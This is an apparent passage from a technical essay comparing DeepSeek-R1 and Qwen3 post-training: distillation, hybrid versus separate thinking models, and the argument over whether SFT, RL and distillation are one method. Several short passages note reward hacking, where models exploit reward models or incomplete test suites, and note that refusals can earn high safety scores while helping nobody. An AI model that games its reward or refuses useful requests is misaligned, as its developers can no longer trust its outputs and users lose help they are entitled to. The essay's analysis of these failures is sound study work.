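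The preferences in this data came from people, as InstructGPT's did, whereas R1's came from another model's verdicts. DeepSeek had a separate reward model for safety, but the Qwen Team lists no safety task among its five abilities. TechTalks' *Alibaba’s Qwen3* (2025), a summary from the time of the launch, includes minimizing undesired outputs among the stage's aims, and the preference data may well have covered some of that. Even so, the tests that the Qwen Team groups under "Alignment Tasks" measure instruction following, general preferences and writing, and none measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. The Qwen Team therefore uses "alignment" mostly to mean doing what users ask and matching what people prefer.

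### Strong-to-weak distillation

The Qwen Team trained the other six models (0.6B to 14B, plus the 30B-A3B) using a two-phase process it calls strong-to-weak distillation.

In the off-policy phase, the student trains on responses that the larger models generated in both thinking and non-thinking modes. It learns basic reasoning and how to switch between the two modes.

In the on-policy phase, the student writes its own responses in either mode, and Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B acts as the teacher. Training brings the student's *logits*, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, into line with the teacher's by minimizing the KL divergence between the two. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, describe the general technique as minimizing a divergence at every token along text that the student has written. With $\pi_\theta$ for the student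 and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, one common version of the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Suppose the student is partway through an algebra problem and gives a plus sign a probability of 0.6 and a minus sign 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at that token is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) ≈ 0.75, and training reduces it by shifting probability from plus to minus. If the two models agreed, the divergence would be zero. This corrects the student at the token where it went wrong. GRPO cannot do that because it gives each response a single score.

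The Qwen Team compared the on-policy phase with RL on the 8B model. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, taken after the off-policy phase, and used only mathematics and code problems. The scores in brackets are the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. MATH-500 tests mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science.

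| 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| After RL | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than RL on every benchmark with a tenth of the computing. The team also concludes from the bracketed scores that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve, while RL does not. The support for this conclusion is thin, because each AIME exam has only 30 problems, and the rises from 90.0 to 93.3 and from 83.3 to 86.7 each represent one extra problem.

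The compute comparison also has limits. The 1,800 GPU-hours cover the student's training from the shared checkpoint but exclude the training of the teacher, which must already have gone through all four stages. The team says elsewhere in the report that distillation needs a tenth of the GPU-hours of the four-stage process, but this experiment compares it only with RL on mathematics and code, so it doesn't test how distillation compares with general RL on helpfulness or style.

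The teacher also has to know something that the student doesn't. Adhinarta and colleagues studied *self-distillation*, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information, such as a successful solution to the problem. They trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems for 200 steps and tested it on new problems. RL with GRPO raised its score by 3.7 points, while self-distillation lowered it by 2.5. Feedback on every token was therefore not enough to make distillation better than RL.

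Others had reported that a second self-distillation method improved mathematical reasoning. The extra information used in this method made little difference to the teacher's predictions, and most of the benefit came from transferring thinking-mode behaviour to the student. This suggests that a Qwen3 model's two modes remain quite distinct, even though they share one set of weights.

### How the two pipelines differ

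The table compares R1 with the two Qwen3 models that went through all four stages.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the cold start | Base model, with R1-Zero's edited solutions | Base model, with QwQ-32B's filtered solutions |
| Start of reasoning RL | Cold-start model | Cold-start model |
| Start of the second SFT | Base model again | Reasoning RL model |
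| Start of the last RL stage | Second SFT model | Fused model |
| Do the weights from reasoning RL carry over? | No, only its text does | Yes |
| Rewards in reasoning RL | Rules for accuracy, format and language | Rules that check the answer |
| Rewards in the last RL stage | Rules, plus reward models for helpfulness and safety | Rules, a language model with reference answers, and a reward model for human preferences |
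| Purpose of the third stage | Combine reasoning with writing and other general skills | Add a non-thinking mode and keep the thinking mode intact |

The biggest difference between the two pipelines is whether the weights from reasoning RL carry over. Qwen3 began fusion with those weights, whereas R1 kept only the effects of RL that training on the selected text could reproduce. The same four stage names therefore describe two different procedures, and a result about how the stages interact in one pipeline may not hold for the other.

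### The return to separate models

Alibaba gave up the combined model within three months. On 21 July 2025 it released an update of the 235B model that works only in non-thinking mode. In an accompanying statement on X, the Qwen Team said that after talking with the community and thinking it over, it had decided to train "Instruct and Thinking models separately" to get "the best quality possible". ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* reported the statement, and Nebius (2025), a cloud provider that offers the models, quotes it in English. Qwen's documentation similarly cites community input and "insights from further research".

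The updated series, Qwen3-2507, came in three sizes (235B, 30B and 4B), each with an Instruct and a Thinking version, according to Qwen's code repository. Simon Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split a reversal of April's approach. Qwen reported large improvements in both versions, but the split was not the only change. The new models accept much longer inputs and, according to Qwen's model card, the 235B Thinking version also produces longer reasoning. The improvements therefore don't cleanly measure how much combining the modes had reduced performance.

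Junyang Lin, one of Qwen3's core contributors, later explained in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that the main difficulty in merging the two modes was the data. Customers who use a model to label or rewrite text in bulk want short, cheap answers in a fixed format, while a good thinking model has to use many tokens on a hard problem and explore several approaches. These aims conflict, and without very careful data the result is "mediocre in both directions": the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less reliable and more expensive. Lin concedes that the team did not get everything right in balancing the merger against the quality and variety of its data. Many customers also didn't need a combined model because they only wanted the cheap direct answers.

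Lin published the essay in late March 2026, according to gu-log's *From 'Thinking' to 'Doing'* (2026). He had left Alibaba by then, according to *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失* on the Chinese site TMTPost. Lin is recalling work he took part in and gives no measurements, but his account fits what Alibaba did next. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a later family of models that also handle images and video. For these models, the Qwen Team again split post-training into thinking and non-thinking versions "to address distinct application requirements".

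Other developers went the opposite way. Lin points out that Anthropic presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a single model with both modes, and that DeepSeek moved towards the same design with V3.1. He still thinks a combined model is the right goal, provided it can vary its effort smoothly rather than switch between two separate behaviours.

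## The view that all the stages are one method

About a year before R1, DeepSeek's researchers argued that most post-training methods are versions of a single one. Their paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gave one formula that covers SFT, rejection sampling and several RL algorithms, and classed them all as "either direct or simplified RL techniques". Later work added on-policy distillation, which the Qwen Team used for its smaller models. On this view, R1 and Qwen3 went through reinforcement learning from start to finish, and the stages differ only in where the responses came from, what earned a reward and how strongly the reward counted.

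### One formula for every update

The formula gives the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters θ:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} C(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

The prompts $x$ and responses $y$ come from a data source $\mathcal{D}$, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that raises the log-probability of one token fastest. The *gradient coefficient* $C$, which the reward and the algorithm together determine, sets the size and sign of that token's contribution to the update. A positive coefficient makes the token more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and a token with a coefficient of zero contributes nothing.

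The table lists the six methods that the DeepSeek researchers analysed. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

| Method | Source of the responses | Source of the reward | Gradient coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed dataset | Human selection of the examples | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The SFT model | A rule | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
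| Online rejection sampling | The current model | A rule | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| DPO | The SFT model, in pairs | Preferences, or a rule in mathematics | Between 0 and 1 for the preferred response, minus the same number for the rejected one |
| PPO | The current model | A reward model | Advantage, estimated with a second network |
| GRPO | The current model | A reward model (rules in most of R1's training) | Advantage within the group, plus a KL term |

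In the earlier group of 16 responses, of which 4 are correct, rejection sampling gives tokens in the correct responses a coefficient of 1 and tokens in the others a coefficient of 0. GRPO gives them about +1.73 and −0.58. Both methods train the model towards the four correct responses, but only GRPO also trains it away from the other twelve. GRPO's KL term adds $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$ to each token's coefficient. With R1's β of 0.001, this is only −0.0005 for a token that is now twice as probable as under the reference model.

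The researchers used the formula to plan experiments on a 1.3-billion-parameter mathematics model. They first changed only the data source. Online rejection sampling, which keeps drawing fresh responses from the model in training, did about as well as the offline version early on and clearly better later, once the model differed more from the one that supplied the offline responses. GRPO did better than online rejection sampling, but this comparison is harder to interpret because GRPO used a trained reward model instead of a rule, so both the reward source and the coefficient changed.

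The derivation also assumes that the model takes one step per batch of responses, in which case GRPO's clipping has no effect. R1 took 16 steps per batch, but the clipping is easy to add back. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) does so with a factor that switches off the update for some tokens.

### Where a penalized stage would end

Two stages can share an update formula and still lead to different places. A stronger version of the view therefore looks at the model that a stage would produce if training ran until nothing more could improve. For RL with a KL penalty, the quantity to maximize is

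$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof. Taking logarithms of the second equation and rearranging gives

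$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Substituting this for the reward in the first equation makes the reference model cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the result as an instance of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief about what to write and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

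Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The optimum answers correctly with probability

$$\frac{0.25\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.25\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.75}.$$

The optimal policy answers correctly 48% of the time at β = 1, 71% at β = 0.5 and 95% at β = 0.25, approaching 100% as β approaches zero. The gradient coefficient explains why training would stop at this optimum. Wang and colleagues include the penalty in the coefficient, which becomes $r - \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At β = 1, the coefficient at the optimum is 1 − ln(0.475/0.25) ≈ 0.36 for a correct answer and 0 − ln(0.525/0.75) ≈ 0.36 for a wrong one. When every response has the same coefficient, the gradient updates cancel on average.

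The reward raises the probability of all correct answers by the same factor. If one correct answer is twice as probable as another under the reference model, it is also twice as probable under the optimum, whatever β is. As β approaches zero, the optimum therefore approaches the reference model's distribution restricted to correct answers. Rejection sampling draws from the same distribution, because it samples from the reference model and discards wrong answers. SFT on enough of those samples would fit that distribution, so rejection sampling followed by SFT has the same ideal result as RL with a vanishing penalty. Neither can produce an answer that has zero probability under the reference model, because multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero.

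RL and SFT measure distance from the target differently. RL minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and SFT minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$. The difference matters only if the model can't match the target exactly. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. SFT's divergence gives a wide curve that covers both peaks and puts more of its weight in the gap between them, while RL's gives a curve that fits only one peak.

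### Supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling has an obvious reward, whereas SFT on demonstrations has none. One can still write it as RL. *GFT* (2026) does so with an identity that holds for a single demonstration $y^*$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

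The left side is the SFT gradient. On the right, the model writes its own responses and gets a reward of 1 only for reproducing the demonstration word for word, with each response weighted by one over its probability. If the demonstration's probability is 0.001, the model reproduces it about once in a thousand tries, and the weight of 1,000 compensates for how rarely this happens. The model would almost never reproduce a worked solution of several thousand tokens, so nobody could train this way. SFT gets the same gradient directly from the demonstration. *GFT* therefore calls SFT a "degenerate" case of RL.

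The weight also distinguishes SFT from ordinary RL. It is larger for examples to which the model assigns a lower probability, and *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) attributes SFT's weaker performance on new problems to this "problematic reward structure". The paper proposes dynamic fine-tuning, which cancels the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 has its loss reduced a hundredfold. The method beat standard SFT on several mathematics, coding and multimodal benchmarks. This result supports using RL terms to analyse SFT, but the improvement came from removing a weight that ordinary RL does not have.

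A different argument applies to SFT on responses that somebody has filtered for quality. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that this kind of SFT maximizes a lower bound on expected reward. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stand for the model that supplied the responses, and let $R$ be 1 for the ones that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. Any positive number $u$ satisfies $u \ge 1 + \log u$, so

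$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,R\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right].$$

On the right, only $R \log \pi_\theta$ depends on the model in training, and maximizing it is SFT on the responses that passed. The bound is exact when the two models assign the same probabilities. When the trained model gives a good response twice its original probability, the true value is 2 and the bound is 1.69. At four times the original probability, they are 4 and 2.39. SFT therefore approximates the RL objective closely at first and less closely as the model improves.

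Qin and Springenberg tightened the bound by weighting each response by the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and reported 66.7% on AIME 2024. *On the Generalization of SFT* tested the weighting and found much less benefit. The weighted version averaged 31.86 across five mathematics benchmarks, against 30.28 for plain SFT, and for one small Llama model it did worse than plain SFT on MATH-500. That paper proposes a rival method, so its test is not neutral either.

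Filtering also has a drawback compared with full RL. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training without negative examples pushes the model to stay close to whatever produced its data. This keeps training stable but limits how far the model can improve before it needs fresh samples.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) go furthest. In *Beyond Imitation*, they prove that SFT is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. They extracted a reward for each token from a model trained by SFT, used those rewards for RL, and got better scores on instruction-following benchmarks than with SFT alone.

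These results fit some of R1's training data better than the rest. The 600,000 reasoning samples in its second SFT passed a correctness check, so the lower bound applies to them straightforwardly. The general samples include examples that DeepSeek had already used to train V3. For those examples, the "reward" is just the decision to include a response in the dataset. Calling that decision a reward is mathematically valid, but it adds no information about what makes the response good.

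### On-policy distillation as a reward on every token

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, turn the on-policy distillation loss, the KL divergence of student from teacher, into an RL objective by adding and subtracting the log-probability under a third model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

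This is KL-penalized RL with β = 1 and a reward of $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With that reward, the optimal policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}} \times \pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}} = \pi_T$, which is the teacher. The third model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, cancels, so it can be any model.

In practice, a program scores each token the student writes with $\log(\pi_T/\pi_\theta)$. In the algebra example from Qwen3's distillation, the student gives a plus sign probability 0.6 and a minus sign 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. A plus scores ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79, and a minus scores ln(0.9/0.4) ≈ +0.81. The average score, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.75, which is the negative of the KL divergence.

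On-policy distillation and RL are similar enough to share most of their code. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the method as a one-line change to an RL program that already has a KL penalty: the programmer replaces the reference model with the teacher. The company started with a Qwen3-8B-Base model that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT, and raised its score to 70% with about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. LMSYS (2026), an open-source AI group, describes the same idea in the Miles training software, which does pure distillation when the task reward is set to zero and combines distillation with RL when it is nonzero.

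Yang and colleagues also multiplied the distillation reward by a factor λ. The optimum is then proportional to $\pi_T^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\lambda}$. If the reference model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8 (with one alternative token), the student's target is 0.67 for λ = 0.5, 0.8 for λ = 1, and 0.94 for λ = 2. When λ is above 1, the student moves further from the reference than the teacher did, in the same direction. In one experiment, the teachers were copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each trained by RL in its own domain, and a single student trained with λ above 1 outperformed all of them. Song and Zheng add that performance is worse and responses are longer when the factor is too large.

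The reward on each token still measures agreement with the teacher rather than success at the task. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a small student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooks that they melt. The teacher's probabilities heavily penalize the tokens that start the wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from the text before it. A verifiable reward would penalize the response solely because that answer is wrong. Song and Zheng also cite a constructed case in which a step towards a better-scoring teacher lowers the student's expected reward.

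The training runs also differ from the theorem in how they credit tokens. The equivalence concerns whole responses, where an early token should get credit or blame for the later ones it leads to, but most implementations reward each token only for itself. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that counting the later tokens is more correct mathematically, but found that it didn't improve performance.

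### A moving reference and a changing reward

The formula for the optimum requires a reference model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps when training R1. Without a fixed reference model, the training may seem to have no single optimum. In the earlier *DeepSeekMath* work, the researchers also retrained the reward model between rounds.

In the ideal case a moving reference is harmless. If the first stage reaches its optimum and its result becomes the reference for the second, the factors multiply:

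$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1 \exp\!\left(\frac{r_2}{\beta_2}\right) \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2}{\beta_2}\right).$$

Two rounds of training with the same reward at β = 1 raise the model's accuracy from 25% to 48% and then to 71%. One round at β = 0.5 would also reach 71%, so replacing the reference model between rounds only weakens the penalty.

However, R1 didn't reach these optima. At the optimum with β = 0.001, a correct answer's probability grows by a factor of $e^{1000}$ relative to a wrong one's. If R1-Zero had reached the optimum in its first 400 steps, it would have solved almost every training question that the base model had a realistic chance of solving, leaving almost nothing to learn in the other 25 periods. Yet the word "wait" became common in its reasoning only after step 8,000. The final model therefore depended on when DeepSeek stopped training and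 on how training had proceeded up to that point.

A defender can reply that stopping early also keeps the model near its starting point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. DeepSeek did something like this when it limited preference training to 400 steps to avoid reward hacking. This reply keeps the general idea of improving reward without moving the model too far, but it gives up the exact formula needed to calculate where a stage ends.

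The two-stage equation is also a reply to the objection that the reward changes from correctness in the early RL to helpfulness and safety later. The ideal result is the same as if the developers had added the two rewards from the start, each divided by its own β. DeepSeek did add them within R1's last RL stage. By this reasoning, a sequence of RL stages is a single optimization of a combined reward, and the order of the stages doesn't matter.

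SFT does not fit the sum because it has no penalty for moving away from the previous model. Run to its optimum, it would reproduce the distribution of the training examples, whatever the model had learned before. The exception is SFT on filtered samples that the previous model generated, which amounts to an RL stage with a penalty that approaches zero. R1's 600,000 reasoning samples fit that exception, apart from further filtering for readability, and so do the thinking examples in Qwen3's fusion stage. R1's reused V3 data does not, because it brings in behaviour from outside the sequence that no reward in the earlier stages accounts for. The theory therefore predicts that the order of stages matters once the pipeline includes ordinary SFT. Lv and colleagues cite work in which SFT followed by RL gave significantly different results from RL followed by SFT on the same model.

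### How much the common form rules out

Lv and colleagues make room for ordinary SFT by building imitation into the objective:

$$J_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution the demonstrations are drawn from, and μ sets their weight. The gradient of the first term is the RL gradient, and the gradient of the second is μ times the SFT gradient. The paper concludes that RL and SFT optimize a common objective and can share a training run "without intrinsic conflict".

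To use this, the researchers devised Hybrid Post-Training, which chooses between SFT and RL for each question. The model attempts each question eight times. For Qwen models, if all eight attempts fail, the model trains on a supplied solution with SFT. Otherwise, it learns from its own attempts with RL. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first on six mathematics benchmarks and then on two tests from outside the training domain. LUFFY is an earlier method that mixes demonstrations into RL.

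| Training | Mathematics | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| GRPO only | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5 | 49.3 |
| LUFFY | 49.8 | 60.1 |
| Hybrid Post-Training | 52.7 | 62.3 |

The hybrid also won on a smaller Qwen model and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although with the 7B model plain SFT scored slightly higher than the hybrid on AIME 2025 alone (22.8 against 21.9). So the method works, at least for mathematics, but it is less clear whether it supports the theory. Each question gets one loss or the other, and a developer would have the same reason to switch between them if they were separate methods, one suited to questions the model can't yet solve and the other to those it sometimes can.

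The common objective has a similar weakness. It reduces to RL when μ is zero and to SFT when the reward is zero, but anyone can combine two unrelated goals this way by taking a weighted sum. Lv and colleagues also concede that, from an RL perspective, neither of the usual ways of weighting demonstrations has a full theoretical justification, because both assume data that covers far more possible responses than any real dataset.

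The DeepSeek formula is even more permissive. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss that depends on the parameters only through token probabilities is a sum of terms $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, each with some coefficient. Pretraining fits the formula, with web text as the data source and a coefficient of 1 throughout. Training a model to give wrong answers also fits, with the sign of the reward reversed. The formula does exclude some operations, such as fitting a reward model or averaging the weights of two models, but it doesn't distinguish alignment from any other way of training a language model's outputs. The fact that R1's stages fit it is therefore poor evidence that they are one method.

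Defenders can point to two results that the shared form has produced. Dynamic fine-tuning came from asking what reward SFT implies, and the student that outperformed its teachers was trained by treating distillation as RL and scaling up the reward. This transfer of ideas would be surprising if the methods had nothing in common beyond the chain rule. But both results came from changing the coefficient or the reward, which the formula does not specify.

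## The view that the stages are separate optimizations

One argument that R1 and Qwen3 use several methods is that the shared formula does not specify the reward. In the earlier group of 16 solutions, GRPO gave each of the four correct ones an advantage of +1.73. If the model instead writes 16 poems, and a reward model rates four of them 5 and the other twelve 2, the four better poems also get +1.73. The updates have the same form and size, even though an answer key picked out the solutions and a model of someone's taste picked out the poems. On this view, the stages are separate optimizations because they aim at different things, a difference that does not show up in GRPO's arithmetic.

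### Who or what decides that an output is good

The table lists what counted as success at each stage of R1's training, with an example of an output that could pass and still let a user down.

| Stage of R1 | What decides | Standard | What could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | A correctness check, then annotators and a language model imitating them | A right answer, with reasoning in the house style | Friendly reasoning that earns more trust than it deserves |
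| Reasoning RL | An answer key or test suite, plus rules for format and language | A match with the known answer | A right answer reached by faulty reasoning |
| Rejection sampling for the second SFT | Rules, or DeepSeek-V3 with a reference answer, plus readability filters | Pass or fail | A correct solution twice as long as it need be |
| General RL, helpfulness | A reward model trained on DeepSeek-V3's verdicts | Better than the alternatives | A persuasive wrong answer |
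| General RL, safety | A reward model trained on responses labelled safe or unsafe | The company's guidelines | A refusal that helps nobody |

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the motivation for its cold start as "primarily product-driven", because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. DeepSeek's researchers had skipped SFT before R1-Zero's training on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model explores. They acknowledged that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond "current human priors", but still had annotators rewrite it. The cold start therefore made the reasoning more appealing to readers, but may have weakened the problem-solving that the next stage rewarded. Qwen3's cold start has the same name but was meant to teach basic reasoning patterns for RL to build on, and its annotators judged accuracy rather than style.

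The check on the second SFT's data was in one respect stricter than the accuracy reward used earlier in reasoning RL. A correct final answer earned that reward regardless of the reasoning before it. When checking the SFT data for problems that no simple rule could grade, DeepSeek instructed DeepSeek-V3 to accept an answer only if both its reasoning and its conclusion agreed with the reference.

Preference data compares responses. Lambert points out that the chosen response in a pair only has to be better than the other one, so a model can learn from a pair even when both responses are wrong. If 16 solutions to a problem are all wrong, an answer key gives the model nothing to learn from, but a reward model would still rank them, and training would move the model towards the most appealing one.

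Even the last RL stage, which trained one set of weights in a single run, didn't score any response by all its standards. DeepSeek put each general prompt in either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only that set's reward model scored the responses, alongside the rules for format and language. A response to a safety prompt could earn a high score by refusing, and the reward did not measure whether a safe answer could have been more useful.

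Separate standards need not conflict, but some of R1's did. The language reward made the chain of thought easier to read but slightly lowered task performance. DeepSeek had to trade some correctness for readability, so the two were separate goals.

### How long each standard holds up

The standards also differ in how much optimization they can take before a high score stops indicating a good output. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, bases much of his account of reasoning models on this difference. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes SFT and RLHF as thin stages that use little compute. He argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR, the usual name for the reasoning RL used in R1 and Qwen3) can run for much longer because its rewards are objective and "non-gameable". In an August 2024 passage that Willison quotes, he called a reward model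 "just a vibe check" and warned that a language model soon learns to produce responses that exploit it.

R1's schedule fits this account. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps but limited R1's training on preference rewards to 400 steps for fear of reward hacking. Lambert adds that the developers of several reasoning models, including Mistral's Magistral, dropped the KL penalty, partly because verifiable rewards are less prone to over-optimization. This matters for the previous section's argument, in which the penalty determines where a stage would end. A developer who needs the penalty for one kind of reward but can drop it for another treats the two rewards as different problems, even when the update rule is the same.

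The contrast is one of degree, though. "Non-gameable" is too strong, because a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. DeepSeek selected tests that exposed known wrong solutions, which would have been unnecessary if every test suite were safe to optimize against. Lambert also notes in *Lecture 5*, slides from his course on post-training, that developers have begun to restore the penalty for stability when they train models on long tasks with tools.

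### The case that reasoning RL is not alignment

Lambert's textbook comes close to the bolder claim that reasoning RL trains capability and is not an alignment method. He divides post-training into three kinds of optimization. SFT teaches conversation format and the basis of instruction following. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, aligns the model to human preferences and brings a smaller gain in capabilities. RLVR "boosts performance on verifiable domains". He later describes RLVR as "focused on performance rather than behavior", although there he is explaining why it appeals to developers who adapt models for their own products.

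Lambert illustrates the need for preferences with two poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT. He contrasts asking which poem is better with asking who the president of the United States is, which has a right answer. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* says RLHF was invented for the same reason. For many goals, people can easily judge results but can't write down an exact reward function, as when they compare two backflips.

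Karpathy also treats the training pressures as separate. He writes that evolution optimized human brains for the survival of a tribe, while developers optimize language models for imitating text, "collecting rewards in math puzzles", and winning votes on LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. He thinks this helps explain why the models' abilities are uneven, with peaks near domains where programs can check answers.

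The following argument is a reconstruction that uses distinctions from Lambert and Karpathy, though neither of them makes it. Alignment training moves a model towards what people want, so its training signal must contain information about what they want. An answer key in mathematics contains almost none. Two developers could disagree about everything else in an assistant, such as whether it should be blunt or gentle and which medical questions it should refuse, and still write the same answer key for a set of integrals. Training on that key therefore gives the model no information about which developer's preferences to follow.

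The optimum of KL-penalized RL makes the point precisely. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, it multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take any other property of a response, such as whether it explains each step. Among correct responses, the share with that property at the optimum is

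$$\pi^*(\text{explains} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{explains and correct})\,e^{1/\beta}/Z}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})\,e^{1/\beta}/Z} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{explains} \mid \text{correct}).$$

The accuracy reward scales the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the proportions among correct responses do not change. If, before training, three quarters of the correct responses explained their steps, three quarters still would at the optimum, whether or not readers liked the explanations. R1-Zero's mixing of languages is an example of a trait that readers disliked and the accuracy reward did not measure.

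An older result from the InstructGPT paper suggests that skill at standard tasks doesn't automatically make a model produce what users want. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, many of which have a reference answer. On requests from customers, labelers preferred the FLAN model's output to that of the researchers' own SFT model 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's output 26.8% of the time. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the same SFT model. One likely reason is that customers seldom asked for tasks like those in FLAN and T0. Of the prompts the researchers categorized, 45.6% asked for open-ended text and only 3.5% for classification. But the FLAN and T0 models learned by imitation, so this is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning on mathematics.

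The argument also has a gap, because a reward that contains no information about preferences can still change behaviour that people care about. Suppose 80% of a model's correct responses explain their steps, but only 40% of its wrong ones do. At 25% accuracy, half of all responses explain their steps. If training raises accuracy to 95% and leaves those two proportions unchanged, the share rises to 78%, even though the reward doesn't depend on explanations.

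### Checkable rewards for what people want

One reply is that the choice of tasks already expressed what the makers wanted, since DeepSeek rewarded its model for mathematics, code, science and logic because it wanted a model that was good at them. That is true, but the choice of web pages for pretraining also expresses what the makers want, so by this standard every kind of training would be alignment. Convenience also shaped the choice of tasks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check them, and presumably not because its users had no interest in them.

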